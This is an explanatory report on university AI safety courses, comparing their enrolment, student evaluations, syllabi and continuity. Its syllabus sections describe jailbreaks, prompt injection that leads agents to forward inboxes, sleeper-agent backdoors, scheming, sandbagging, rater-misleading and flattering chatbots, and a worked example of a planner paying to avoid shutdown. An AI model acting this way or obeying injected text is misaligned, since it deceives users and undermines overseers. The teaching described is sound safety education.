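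Barak announced CS 2881R in July 2025 to students at Harvard and MIT, which let their students take each other's courses. The 274 people who filled in a form to say they were interested then had to complete "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first class. Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that he was limiting enrolment to keep discussion effective and because computing power was scarce.

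Applicants had to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The staff selected students based on their scores on this assignment, their interest in the course and their backgrounds. The assignment probably also put off people who had only a passing interest or did not want to spend part of their summer training a language model.

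In a typical week, according to Jay and colleagues, students read papers and discussed them online, then came to a class of two and three-quarter hours with a lecture and an experiment by some of their classmates. The online comments helped Barak see which parts of the reading had confused people.

The weekly experiments were optional and ungraded. A group of about four students would test an idea related to the lecture and present the results in about 15 minutes. For the first week, Barak suggested reversing the emergent misalignment result by training a model on answers from one with a "good persona", to see whether good behaviour spread in the same way.

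The suggestion for the second week was to find out which famous person a model should pretend to be in order to do best on standard benchmarks. Students would list 10,000 names and give each name *i* an adjustable score *P*ᵢ. A program would pick a name with probability exp(*P*ᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(*P*ⱼ), begin the prompt with "You are" and that name, and test the model on the benchmarks. It would then adjust the scores *P*ᵢ to pick names that led to better results more often. This is a small example of reinforcement learning, one of that week's topics.

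Barak had worried that about a week was too short for the experiments, but the groups did better than he expected. He also liked hearing about failed attempts, because published papers usually leave them out. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, agreed that the experiments were a good idea but thought students needed clearer guidance. He also wanted them to get credit, since they were doing a lot of ungraded work.

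For the midterm assignment, which the staff called a mini-project, students replicated one of five suggested papers and added a small variation, such as trying the method on a different model or dataset. Rinberg favoured this kind of assignment because it is hard to do but fairly easy to mark, since the staff can compare a student's graph with the original. The variation stopped students from simply pointing a coding assistant at the published code. He also thought that academics could usefully check how far published safety results hold, because many papers show little more than that a method worked once.

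For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or attempt something more open-ended. The staff judged the open-ended projects partly on their review of earlier research and their case for why the work mattered. Two groups looked for ways to identify an unknown model by asking it a few questions. Another studied "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to encourage a user's delusions. Each group wrote a one-page proposal and met a teaching assistant, usually Rinberg, for half an hour.

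The groups submitted papers of five to ten pages on 3 December and brought printed posters to class a week later. The course website hosts the papers and posters, and students published 11 posts on the forum LessWrong. Rinberg hoped this public record would help the students find further work in AI safety.

He doubted that the course would have gone as well with only undergraduates. The staff gave fairly loose instructions and paid little attention to grades, which worked because the students wanted to learn. Some undergraduates did take the course, alongside graduate students in science, engineering and law. One undergraduate, a final-year computer science student, wrote in Harvard's evaluation that some Python experience was enough preparation.

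### What did Harvard's students think of it?

Harvard's official evaluation lists 65 students, of whom 44 answered at least part of the questionnaire and 35 rated the course overall. Their average rating was 4.43 out of 5, against a department average of 3.99. The table shows they were less happy with the feedback they received.

| Question | Answers | Course average | Department average |
|---|---|---|---|
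| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Readings and other materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Usefulness of the teacher's feedback | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

Rinberg put the size of the class at 69, four more than Harvard's count of 65. Neither he nor Harvard explains the difference. Harvard's system may have left out a few MIT students, or some students may have dropped the course between the two counts. Rinberg may also have counted everyone on a class mailing list. The four extra people could be the course's four teaching fellows, but the matching number may be a coincidence. It is safest to say that the class had between 65 and 69 students.

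The 30 listed students who gave no overall rating may have liked the course less. For the average of all 65 to fall to the department's average of 3.99, those 30 would have had to rate it about 3.5 on average, nearly a full point below their classmates, which is possible but a large gap. Including them also puts the course at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the department's average presumably leaves out students who didn't answer.

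A more serious problem with the comparison is that Barak's students had competed for their places, whereas students in some other courses may have had no choice about enrolling. As reasons for taking the Harvard course, 22 students ticked "elective" and 14 ticked a degree or department requirement. Those 14 could probably have met the requirement with other courses, since nothing suggests that Harvard makes anyone take this one.

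Many of the complaints were about organisation. When the course began, its web page said only that Barak would decide the assignments and projects later. One student already had another team project that term and hadn't set aside time for a second. Another reported that requirements or deadlines often changed with less than a week's notice. One student found it "a bit chaotic" that the course used Slack for messages, Perusall for readings, Google Forms for submitting assignments and a separate website for the syllabus.

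The late start probably made the final projects worse. Students began them in early November and had about a month. Several wrote that they had wanted the instructions sooner. Rinberg agreed and recommended that future teachers start the projects earlier and publish the marking criteria with each assignment. Some of these problems were to be expected in a new course whose staff were still writing the assignments.

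Some students wanted more discussion among themselves, as well as more time to question speakers. The harshest critic partly blamed the group tables, which made it hard to see the rest of the class. The same student pointed out that Barak often mentioned critics of AI's effect on the climate, and partly disagreed with them, but never opened the subject to discussion. But of the 27 students who rated how well Barak encouraged participation, 25 chose one of the top two grades.

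The size of the class may explain part of the difference. In a class of 65, a lively discussion can still leave most students silent, and a guest with a prepared talk has time for only a few questions. Discussion also takes time from other planned material. In one class, students wrote their own rules for how an AI model should behave. Barak found the conversation fascinating, but the exercise ran over, so he had to postpone the student experiment and skip some of his material.

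Some students wanted more technical work. One had enjoyed homework zero and was surprised that the course itself was mostly reading. Students reported working an average of about five and a half hours a week outside class, and 10 of 32 called the course easy or very easy, while five found it difficult. During the term, Barak had worried that students might learn less when classes became too philosophical, but he found it hard to set weekly homework for a course whose topics ranged from jailbreaks to economics.

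### Shibaura: planning tests without programming

The course by Phan and colleagues at Shibaura Institute of Technology had 35 students in 2024, about half as many as Harvard's. It met for three and a half hours on seven Wednesday mornings. Some students knew little about machine learning, and the teachers wanted everyone to learn how to plan an evaluation, so they left out programming.

A typical class began with about 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks. Students then worked on a problem for an hour in seven fixed groups. In the last half-hour or so, the groups gave short presentations and took questions from each other. This format gave every student a small group to talk to each week, which Harvard's lectures did not guarantee.

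For the midterm, each group chose one way an AI system can fail, such as inventing facts or exploiting a badly chosen reward. The students explained the risk, proposed a way to test for it and suggested one or two remedies. The final project expanded on this exercise. The groups also had to identify who might be harmed and decide in advance what result would count as success. They gave a presentation and wrote a report of more than two pages. The final project was worth 50% of the grade, the midterm 30% and attendance 20%.

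Some flaws in a plan appear only when someone tries it. For example, a group might propose 50 trick questions to test whether a chatbot invents facts, then discover when they run the test that the answers are too vague to score. Harvard's students would have found such problems in their replications, while Shibaura's had to rely on comments from teachers and classmates. But Shibaura's format is open to people who cannot train a model, including many who may later have to judge other people's evaluations.

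Nineteen students replied to an anonymous survey at the end of the course. Sixteen felt they had at least somewhat achieved the goal for ethics and safety reasoning, one was neutral and two chose "not at all achieved". Sixteen were satisfied with the course, and 15 rated their own engagement as high. In brief written comments, some students wanted small demonstrations with code, and others wanted more discussion and fewer or deeper guest talks. In response, the teachers planned to run short demonstrations themselves, provide a few videos for beginners, and have one or two guest talks instead of three.

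One group's project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Phan and colleagues call this anecdotal. It shows that the course could lead to research, but we can't infer much from it about the other six groups.

### Why a satisfied class may not have learned much

Students can enjoy a course and feel sure they understand the subject without being able to do anything new. A good speaker might make them think they could spot a flawed evaluation, for example, but the only way to find out whether they can is to give them one to examine. Neither the Harvard nor the Shibaura survey included such a test.

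Phan and colleagues acknowledge most of the problems with their survey. Students took it only once, at the end, so there is no record of what they knew at the start. It was voluntary, so the most satisfied students may have been more likely to reply. The teachers also didn't test students before and after the course, or have someone mark the final reports without knowing who wrote them. Phan and colleagues still describe their design as effective, but their data support only the claim that most of the students who replied thought they had met the course's goals.

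The replies are also suspiciously uniform. When asked how much they had learned about machine learning, its applications and safety, 16 of the 19 students chose one of the top two answers each time, and two chose the lowest. Phan and colleagues suggest that students' confidence about safety kept pace with their technical knowledge because the course taught the two together. It is at least as likely that students answered all three questions from a general impression of the course. The same two people may have chosen the lowest answer each time, either because they got little from the course or because they misread the scale.

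Harvard asked whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work, and 18 of 32 answered "very much so" or "quite a bit". This is more informative than a satisfaction score, because a change in students' plans can affect what they do after the course. But the students were already interested enough to complete a safety assignment over the summer to win a place, and some wrote that the course had strengthened an existing wish to work in the field. Only a later survey could show how many went on to do so.

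The Harvard projects are better evidence than either questionnaire because anyone can read them and judge their quality. But groups produced them and could use AI freely, so readers cannot tell from them what each member understood. The only starting point for comparison is homework zero, for which every student replicated a safety result before the first class. A competent replication in the middle of the term therefore did not necessarily reflect anything students had learned on the course.

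In-class quizzes like Niekum's come closer to measuring what each student knows, because each student takes them without AI. If he gave the same questions in the first and last weeks, he could measure how much the class had improved. To show that the course caused the improvement, he would also need to compare the class with similar students who did not take it, since people interested in AI safety also read about it in their own time.

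### How many students take the courses?

The next table collects the enrolment figures and limits on record for the better-documented courses.

| Course | Enrolled students | Limits and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | 65 to 69 | Capped, with 274 expressions of interest |
| Shibaura, 2024 | 35 | None found |
| Oldenburg, summer 2026 | 1, with 12 expected | None found |
| Stanford, CS 120, autumn 2024 and 2025 | Unknown | Auditors need permission because of room capacity |
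| Princeton, COS 597Q, autumn 2023 | Unknown | Registered students only |
| Princeton, COS 598A, spring 2025 | Unknown | Debate format suits roughly 30 to 50 |
| Toronto, winter 2024 | Unknown | None found |
| UMass Amherst, CS 690S, spring 2026 | Unknown | None found |
| Oxford, October 2025 | Unknown | Lectures open to all Oxford students, laboratory sessions to AIMS students only |

The courses at Harvard and Shibaura are the only two in the table that certainly ran and have a known enrolment. Together they had 100 to 104 students. An average based on them would be misleading, because Harvard's course had a well-known teacher and drew students from two universities, and because large courses are more likely to be written about. The only comparable figure from the early years is for Evans's 2018 seminar in Virginia, which was full with 15 students but was not a dedicated safety course.

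The range for Princeton's 2025 seminar is an estimate of how many students the debates had room for. Henderson planned two panels a week and had ten classes available for them, which makes 20 panels of three to five students, or 60 to 100 places. Each student had to take part twice, so there was room for about 30 to 50 students. The actual class could have been smaller if some students debated more often or Henderson cancelled some panels.

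People who express interest in a course, apply for it, enrol in it or audit it should be counted separately. Harvard received 274 forms from people interested in its course, about four for every student in the class. Many of those people may never have applied, so the forms don't show what share of applicants Harvard rejected. The number who submitted homework zero would be a better measure of serious demand, because the homework took much longer than the few minutes needed to fill in a form, but neither Barak nor Rinberg gives that number.

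A cap also means that enrolment measures the number of places rather than the number of people who wanted one. Barak could probably have enrolled more students. Oldenburg's single registration is weak evidence of low demand, because students may have registered later or may not have known about the seminar. For most other courses, there is no way to tell whether the teacher turned anyone away.

Auditors attend a course without taking it for credit. In CS 120, they can be any Stanford students, postdoctoral researchers, visiting scholars, faculty or staff. The university keeps no official record of auditors, so its enrolment figures don't show how many people sat in on the course. Oxford's enrolment figures would likewise omit a student who came to its open lectures for one morning.

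People outside the universities can also watch recordings of some classes. Harvard put almost all of its classes on YouTube, and Stanford posted many of its lectures online. These viewers don't have to complete the assignments, and nobody marks their work.

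## How have the syllabi changed?

The safety courses of 2018 differed widely. Columbia's mostly covered superintelligence and social policy, while Stanford's mostly covered dependable cars and image classifiers. Since 2023, most teachers have built their courses around language models. They have added classes on interpretability, jailbreaks and deception, and replaced most of the books with recent papers. They still disagree about whether fairness belongs in a safety course and how much theory students need.

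### Six schedules compared

The table compares six course schedules: Stanford's CS 120 in 2024 and 2025, Henderson's course at Princeton, Barak's at Harvard, Niekum's at UMass Amherst, and Toronto's mathematics course, hosted by the Fields Institute. Toronto's figures are in weeks because the institute announced its topics by week.

Each session counts once, under one of nine themes, based on its title. If the title mentions two themes, the session counts under the first. If it mentions none, the session is classified by its announced topics and readings. Introductions, background classes on machine learning, project presentations and sessions with titles too vague to place are listed as "not assigned". The Stanford total for 2025 leaves out two optional workshops on final projects.

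| Theme | Stanford 2024 | Princeton 2025 | Stanford 2025 | Harvard 2025 | UMass Amherst 2026 | Toronto 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments about advanced AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Formal models of agents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from preferences | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
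| Oversight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Governance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Social effects | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Not assigned | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 18 | 13 | 26 | 12 |

Some themes are broader than their names. "Learning from preferences" includes demonstrations, badly specified rewards and written rules for a model, since these are all ways of telling a system what people want. "Arguments about advanced AI" includes forecasts and deception, "robustness" includes proofs that a system will behave as intended, and "social effects" includes war and persuasion as well as work.

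Princeton's class on 5 March 2025 shows how the rule affects the count. In the first half, Barak spoke about making models more resistant to jailbreaks. In the second, students debated how AI affects the people and institutions that use it. All ten suggested readings were for the second half, on subjects such as military escalation and unreliable legal research tools, so the class counts under social effects. Classifying it by the guest talk would put it under robustness, giving Princeton two sessions on robustness and one on social effects.

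Only robustness, learning from preferences and interpretability appear in all six columns. Interpretability has changed most clearly since 2018, when Columbia's students read one early paper on it. The other themes vary from course to course, so there is no standard syllabus yet. The columns are best read as shares of each course, because sessions lasted nearly three hours at Princeton and last 75 minutes at UMass Amherst.

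A course with a zero for a subject may still have covered it. Harvard has no session on evaluations, but Barak promised in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that they would play a significant part, and they did so mainly in the student experiments. For example, the experiment planned for the class on 25 September was to test whether a model that follows its written rules in one area also follows them in others.

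Stanford's two columns are the fairest to compare because the course and teacher stayed the same. Ten of the titles are the same or nearly the same. In 2025, Lamparth cut interpretability from two classes to one, dropped "Troubles of Anthropomorphizing AI" and reduced governance from a full guest lecture to half a class. According to Stanford, he added mental health and social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. He also extended the class on attacks to cover red-teaming and systems of several agents. Some of these changes may only reflect which guests were free.

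### Princeton's seminar, two years apart

Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* arranges the readings for Hazan's 2023 seminar by theme. It lists ten each on the growth of AI capabilities, on rewards and training, and on attacks and red-teaming, as well as nine on interpretability and related methods and four by critics of the concern about AI risk. Hazan also promised some philosophy, including the mind-body problem as it applies to AI.

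In 2025, Henderson kept much of Hazan's technical material, including all ten readings on rewards and training and all three on teaching ethics to models. But he dropped all ten readings on capabilities and all four by critics, which had let Hazan's students read both sides of the argument about whether AI would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Henderson's students mostly started from existing systems. He also dropped the philosophy of mind and added classes on liability and economics.

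He does not explain the change. He may have thought that by 2025 students no longer needed persuading, or he may have preferred to use the time for law, his other field.

The reading on mechanistic interpretability grew from 4 items to 32. Eight of the new items concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers use because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. A feature is more likely than a neuron to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a famous landmark. Henderson also asked how anyone could verify such explanations, and two of the papers he suggested have "An Interpretability Illusion" in their titles.

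### Idealised agents and language models

Grosse taught the Toronto course between the two Princeton seminars. The first half covered idealised models of powerful AI, and the second covered practical methods for language models, including RLHF, interpretability, scalable oversight and ways to keep models harmless under attack. Students also looked at combining language models with social choice theory, to take account of people who want different things.

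One of the idealised models was universal induction, a theory of perfect prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. If ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, the weight of the data *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with *x*. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations dominate. No real computer can carry out this calculation, but the formula says exactly what an ideal predictor would expect next.

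The other was the optimal planner, which always chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Suppose such a planner earns 10 points a day for keeping a warehouse stocked and expects to run for another 30 days. It estimates a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off this morning. It would then lose 300 points, so its expected loss is 30, and it should give up almost 30 points to prevent the shutdown even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

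Grosse included these models because the systems that worried him did not exist yet. He expected real systems to differ from the ideal ones in crucial ways, but students can say precisely what an ideal system would do, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. CHAI's researchers did this in their work on off switches by assuming that the machine was uncertain about what people wanted.

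The language models gave students real systems to work with, where the first half of the course alone would have taught them to reason about imaginary machines. Without that first half, though, students would have had little reason to expect the methods to work on more autonomous systems. Grosse told them it was unclear how well the idea of alignment, which assumes a system with goals, fitted a chatbot, and that this was one of the questions the field had to answer.

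Some later courses focus heavily on one half. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* puts "special emphasis on formalizing ideas", and its lecture notes start with reinforcement learning and move on to reward hacking and uncertainty about rewards. Harvard's course had no session on formal models.

Toronto's mathematics course in autumn 2026 combines the two again, with four weeks on how language models learn, fail and represent information, and two weeks on agents. Much of the formal material now covers several agents rather than one. It includes "open-source game theory", in which each player can read the other's program before choosing, a setup that suits software better than people. Two programs can agree to cooperate if each can verify that the other will do the same, but they could also use this ability to collude against their owners.

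### From copying people to comparing answers

Niekum spends 14 of his 26 sessions on learning from people, while Sadigh's 2018 seminar had one talk on the subject. Niekum wants to show how researchers have tried to set objectives for AI over the years, without holding to a single definition of alignment. The classes follow a rough historical order, and many of the methods address a weakness in an earlier one.

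He starts with behaviour cloning, in which a machine copies what people did in each situation. A small mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one. A car trained only on good driving, for example, has no demonstrations of how to recover after drifting onto the verge.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what the person was aiming for, so that the machine can pursue the same aim in new situations. This is difficult because many aims fit the same behaviour. Maximum entropy methods, taught in a separate class, assume that a person is more likely to choose actions that earn a higher reward, but does not always do so. In the simplest case, the probability of a course of action τ is proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), where *R* is its total reward. Bayesian methods assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead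 of choosing one.

RLHF replaces demonstrations with comparisons. The usual model says that someone prefers answer *A* to answer *B* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))),

where *r* is the score that the machine has to learn. If *A* scores two points more than *B*, people should choose it about 88% of the time. This is an assumption about how people choose, and Niekum has a class on different models of human preference before he moves on to performance guarantees for RLHF and to feedback from AI systems.

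The newer subjects (interpretability, red-teaming, deception and oversight) all fall in the last five weeks before the project presentations. Brown's 2023 course in Utah also emphasized learning from people. Both teachers treat alignment as an extension of earlier work on robots and rewards, whereas Barak started with how companies train language models.

### Experiments on models people use

In 2018, students at Stanford heard how tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier. By 2023, Hazan's reading list included a paper on a similar attack on chatbots, in which strings of characters added to a harmful request made several different models comply. He paired the paper with a news article about the attack's effect on ChatGPT. Henderson's class on misuse in February 2025 had nine suggested readings, including one on whether models that refuse a harmful request still refuse when the user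 puts it in the past tense.

Harvard's students could try such attacks themselves. In the experiment planned for September 2025, a "red team" would collect successful jailbreaks and a "blue team" would check how the model responded when it spent more or less effort on reasoning. This was close to a test of Barak's claim to Princeton's students in March that models became harder to attack when they used more computation to answer, but not when developers used more computation to train them.

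The same class drew on software security. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form, and a badly written program passes it to the database as though it came from the programmer. Prompt injection works similarly. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or an e-mail, and a language model that reads the text may follow it. Software engineers can fix SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model receives both as text.

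Prompt injection matters more when a model can act. An assistant that only summarises e-mails might produce a bad summary, but one that can also send them might forward someone's inbox to a stranger. Such agents had become a separate subject by March 2025, when Henderson held a class on multi-agent systems. The suggested readings covered an attack that hides malicious patches in images to hijack agents operating a computer, and a simulation testing whether language models would form a social contract like the one Thomas Hobbes described. In 2026, Abdelnabi and colleagues announced agents as one of the two main subjects at Tübingen. At Toronto, agents appear in the weeks on jailbreaks and game theory.

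Deception took longer to get its own class. Henderson suggested papers on it in several weeks of spring 2025, including one on models that learn through RLHF to mislead their human raters. That autumn, Barak devoted a class to scheming, reward hacking and deception. Barez covered deceptive alignment on the first day of the Oxford course, along with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Niekum has a class on deception in spring 2026. Henderson's schedule also has a session called "Monitoring and Control".

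The table groups deception with the arguments about advanced AI because it began as one of those arguments. Bostrom's readers in 2018 had to imagine a machine that behaved well until it was strong enough to misbehave. Researchers can now build a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to show some bad behaviour so that they can study it. Barez used a well-known example, the "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

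Such a model is useful for testing whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour, but much less useful for estimating how often models would become deceptive without being trained to. Barak suggested an experiment closer to that question, in which students would give models impossible tasks or conflicting goals and see whether they lied. Lying under pressure is still weaker evidence of danger than deceiving as part of a long-term plan.

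Mental health first appears by name in the syllabi in autumn 2025. Stanford had a guest session on it on 21 October, and Harvard held a session called "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion" three weeks later. Barak's schedule lists regulation, standards and audits under that title, which seem to be left over from an earlier plan.

Henderson had already approached mental health from the technical side, suggesting papers on how training a model to please its users can teach it to manipulate them. This connects the subject to the older problem of reward misspecification. If developers reward a chatbot when users rate a conversation highly, it may learn to flatter a lonely person rather than help them. Neither UMass Amherst nor Toronto has a session on mental health in 2026, so the subject may stay limited to courses with a broad view of safety.

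### What students read

DeChant built much of Columbia's 2018 course around three books. Five years later, Hazan's list had 64 entries, including two books, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. It also included a job announcement from Anthropic, a product video from the defence contractor Palantir and a review of a documentary about killer robots. Niekum uses no textbook and usually sets two readings for each class.

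AI companies now write much of the assigned reading. Hazan labelled 17 entries with the name of an AI developer, and all five papers that Barak assigned before his class on training came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Teachers have little choice on this subject, since few universities can train a large model from scratch. But companies choose which of their methods and failures to disclose, so students also need work by outsiders. Harvard's readings on recursive self-improvement came mostly from independent researchers and research organisations, and included two essays by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, "The Case Against the Singularity" (2020) and "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" (2025).

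It is harder to say how much of the reading is peer-reviewed, because most of the lists give only authors and a year, and machine learning researchers usually post a preprint before presenting the paper at a refereed conference. Nearly all the journals Henderson names, such as the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, are in his weeks on law and economics. He also assigned articles from American law reviews, which students usually edit, and an antitrust case against the property software company RealPage.

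Forum posts also serve as technical sources. Hazan's list included one on steering a language model by adding a vector to its internal activity. Henderson suggested several, including one on the "logit lens" by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The method shows which word a language model would output if its calculation stopped partway through. Toronto's mathematics course now covers the method, although the original post did not have to pass peer review.

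Stanford's 2025 course refers to newspaper articles on the effects of AI, so its page includes advice on how to get access to newspapers. The 2024 page has no such advice. Textbooks are also starting to come back. Toronto's suggested reading for 2026 includes *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, as well as lecture notes from three earlier courses. A textbook gives newcomers a common vocabulary, but its chapters on current models will date quickly.

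### Does fairness belong in a safety course?

Hazan called fairness very important but left it out of his seminar because other Princeton courses covered it. His reading list did include an article on why people worried about AI ethics and people worried about AI safety were so divided, and it had a heading for criticism "From AI ethics".

His arrangement works for students who take both kinds of course. But he required only a course in machine learning, so a student could learn a lot about jailbreaks without ever studying a biased hiring system.

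Grosse thought that most current harms, including unfair decisions and loss of privacy, followed directly from what people had designed AI to do. He thought more general and autonomous systems would bring dangers that nobody had intended or thought to check for. Because of this difference, his course was about the unintended dangers, though he described the current harms as pressing too.

This distinction is less clear in practice. An employer who trains a system on past hiring decisions wants good staff, not the prejudices of earlier managers. If the system copies the prejudices, its objective was a poor stand-in for what the employer wanted, just like an objective that rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it collects.

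Stanford's "Aligning Superintelligence" has a narrower scope, leaving out governance and misuse as well as bias. Stanford explains that when someone uses AI for a bad purpose, the misalignment is between humans, not between a human and an AI. The narrower scope leaves more time for the hard problem of how to make a machine obey its operator, but students don't consider who that operator should be.

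Other teachers include at least some of this material. CS 120's overview lists "fairness and data limitations" first among safety issues. According to the course page, the course uses work by a wide range of scholars because white men in rich countries have written much of the literature on existential risk. Henderson's class on oversight covered the question of whose values a model should follow. He also suggested a study of software that screens reports of child maltreatment, a subject DeChant's students had encountered in 2018.

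Barak's first plan, in *Call for suggestions*, listed bias as one of eight ways AI could go wrong, but none of his 13 session titles mentions it. He may have discussed it in sessions on other topics, but a teacher who tries to cover every kind of harm has to give some of them very little time.

### Theory or experiment?

People who taught AI safety disagreed about method before most of these courses existed. In 2022, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* praised Ngo's curriculum as the best conceptual overview but argued that students also needed an introduction to experimental research with machine learning. In 2025, readers who answered Barak's call for suggestions worried instead about too little conceptual material.

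One commenter suggested a class on barriers, which are reasons why whole families of solutions must fail. The idea came from computer science, where researchers have proved that several broad types of argument cannot settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. These proofs save others from trying those arguments. In AI safety, the commenter thought, people might get only one chance to build a safe superhuman system, which would rule out any method that depends on observing one first.

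Another reader asked for an overview of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. The reader was especially interested in how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot predict. Few people still worked on the field's hardest questions in decision theory. The reader conceded that these questions looked like "a bit of a detour", but studying them could reveal obstacles that would also arise in experiments.

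Barak knew the related mathematics well, because his own field studies how a weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger party. Suppose a woman who cannot tell red from green holds a ball of each colour, and a friend claims that they look different. She hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who sees the colours will always be right, but one who is bluffing has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the balls look different to her friend, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

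He replied that he nevertheless planned to keep the course "very empirical". He gave no reason there, but his introduction to the course suggests one. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly improved AI on an objective once they could measure it, but that safety was hard to measure because it could depend on rare worst cases or on behaviour, such as cheating, that is difficult to define. He also wanted students to ask whether each problem and each remedy would get better or worse as AI systems grew, a question that experiments on models of different sizes can begin to answer.

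The reader answered that every rigorous experimental science uses theory, that Barak had not taught cryptography by experiment alone, and that safety, like cryptography, involves an adversary who looks for weaknesses. The comparison is a good one. Cryptographers want proofs because a code that has survived a thousand attacks may fail against the next. But their proofs start from an exact definition of security, and AI safety has few such definitions. The reader also suspected that a full theory of how agents reason with limited computing power might be too ambitious to finish before AGI arrived.

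A third commenter wanted the course to tackle "the Hard Part of Alignment" directly, which meant giving a model the right values and being certain that they would last as it grew. Someone replied that mathematicians rarely attack P versus NP directly, because the direct approaches have failed, and instead work on smaller problems that might help. The commenter largely accepted this, but pointed out that there was still no good resource that clearly stated what the hard part was, which a course could provide without having to solve it.

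A researcher at Redwood Research asked for a reasonably large share of the course to be about scheming. This request fit Barak's approach more easily. Barak wanted to cover why a model might recognise whether it was in training, in a test or in real use, and behave differently in each. The question matters to theorists, and students can study it on existing models.

Barak had intended 80% of his course to be technical, but 5 of the 11 classes with an assigned theme were about governance or social effects. "Capabilities vs. Safety" counts as governance here because Barak, posting as boazbarak, had scheduled responsible scaling and catastrophic risks for that date and described them as policy topics. The student experiments made up some of the technical shortfall.

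Toronto's mathematics course comes closer to what the theorists wanted. Week 10 is scheduled to cover decision theory, power-seeking and corrigibility in a total of three hours of lectures.

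## What does it take to start a course and keep it going?

A new course on AI safety needs a teacher with time to prepare it, assistants who understand the research, and often some money for computing. To last, it also needs someone who will teach it again. Three of the 27 dedicated courses on record have clearly run more than once under the same teacher, and a fourth was due to run again in autumn 2026. Princeton has taught the subject twice, but with a different professor and course number each time.

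### Which courses came back?

The table covers the three dedicated courses from 2018 and eight later ones, including every course with a known or probable second run.

| Course | Known terms | Teacher and number | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy" | Spring 2018 | DeChant, COMS W3995 | No later page found |
| Stanford, "Seminar on AI Safety" | Spring 2018 | Sadigh, CS 521 | Probably, in 2020 |
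| Berkeley, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence" | Probably autumn 2018 | Critch and Russell, probably CS 294-149 | No later page found |
| Utah, "Human-AI Alignment" | Autumn 2022, autumn 2023 | Brown, CS 6960 in 2022 | Yes, but no page found after 2023 |
| Princeton, "AI Safety & Alignment" | Autumn 2023, spring 2025 | Hazan, COS 597Q; then Henderson, COS 598A | Yes, with a new teacher and number |
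| Queens College, philosophy course | Autumn 2023, 2025 | Angelou, Phil 122 in 2025 | Probably, with the same teacher |
| Toronto, "AI Alignment" | Winter 2024 | Grosse, number unknown | No later page found |
| Stanford, "Introduction to AI Safety" | Autumn 2024, autumn 2025 | Lamparth, CS 120 | Yes, but no page found for 2026 |
| Harvard, "AI Safety" | Autumn 2025, autumn 2026 | Barak, CS 2881R | Yes, with the same teacher and number |
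| UMass Amherst, "AI Alignment" | Spring 2026, autumn 2026 | Niekum, CS 690S | Scheduled, with the same teacher and number |
| UMass Amherst, "Trustworthy & Responsible AI" | Autumn 2026 | COMPSCI 684, formerly CS 690F | Probably ran earlier under the old number |

A missing page is weak evidence that a course ended. A statement from the department, or a full set of later timetables without the course, would be better evidence, but neither is on record for any course in the table. Columbia's and Berkeley's courses and Toronto's alignment course may have stopped after one term, or continued for years with web pages that have since disappeared. The 2026 mathematics course at the Fields Institute is a separate course, not a second run of Grosse's.

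Stanford's seminar is the only 2018 course with evidence of a later run. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* (2020) records a $6,500 grant that January to pay for visiting experts' travel. Sadigh therefore planned to teach the seminar again two years after the first known run. Universities closed their campuses in March because of the pandemic, so some of the experts may never have travelled. Stanford's safety centre still listed the seminar among its courses in 2026.

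Hazan's Princeton seminar had no permanent course number. Princeton listed it under COS 597 as "Advanced Topics in Computer Science: AI Safety and Alignment", and the department used the same number with other letters for unrelated subjects, including generative models (COS 597O) and a control theory course that Hazan had taught (COS 597D). His *Teaching* page lists the safety seminar only for autumn 2023, so he probably did not teach it again. The subject continued at Princeton because a second professor, Henderson, wanted to teach it. His version had a different number, so a search for the original one would suggest that the subject had disappeared.

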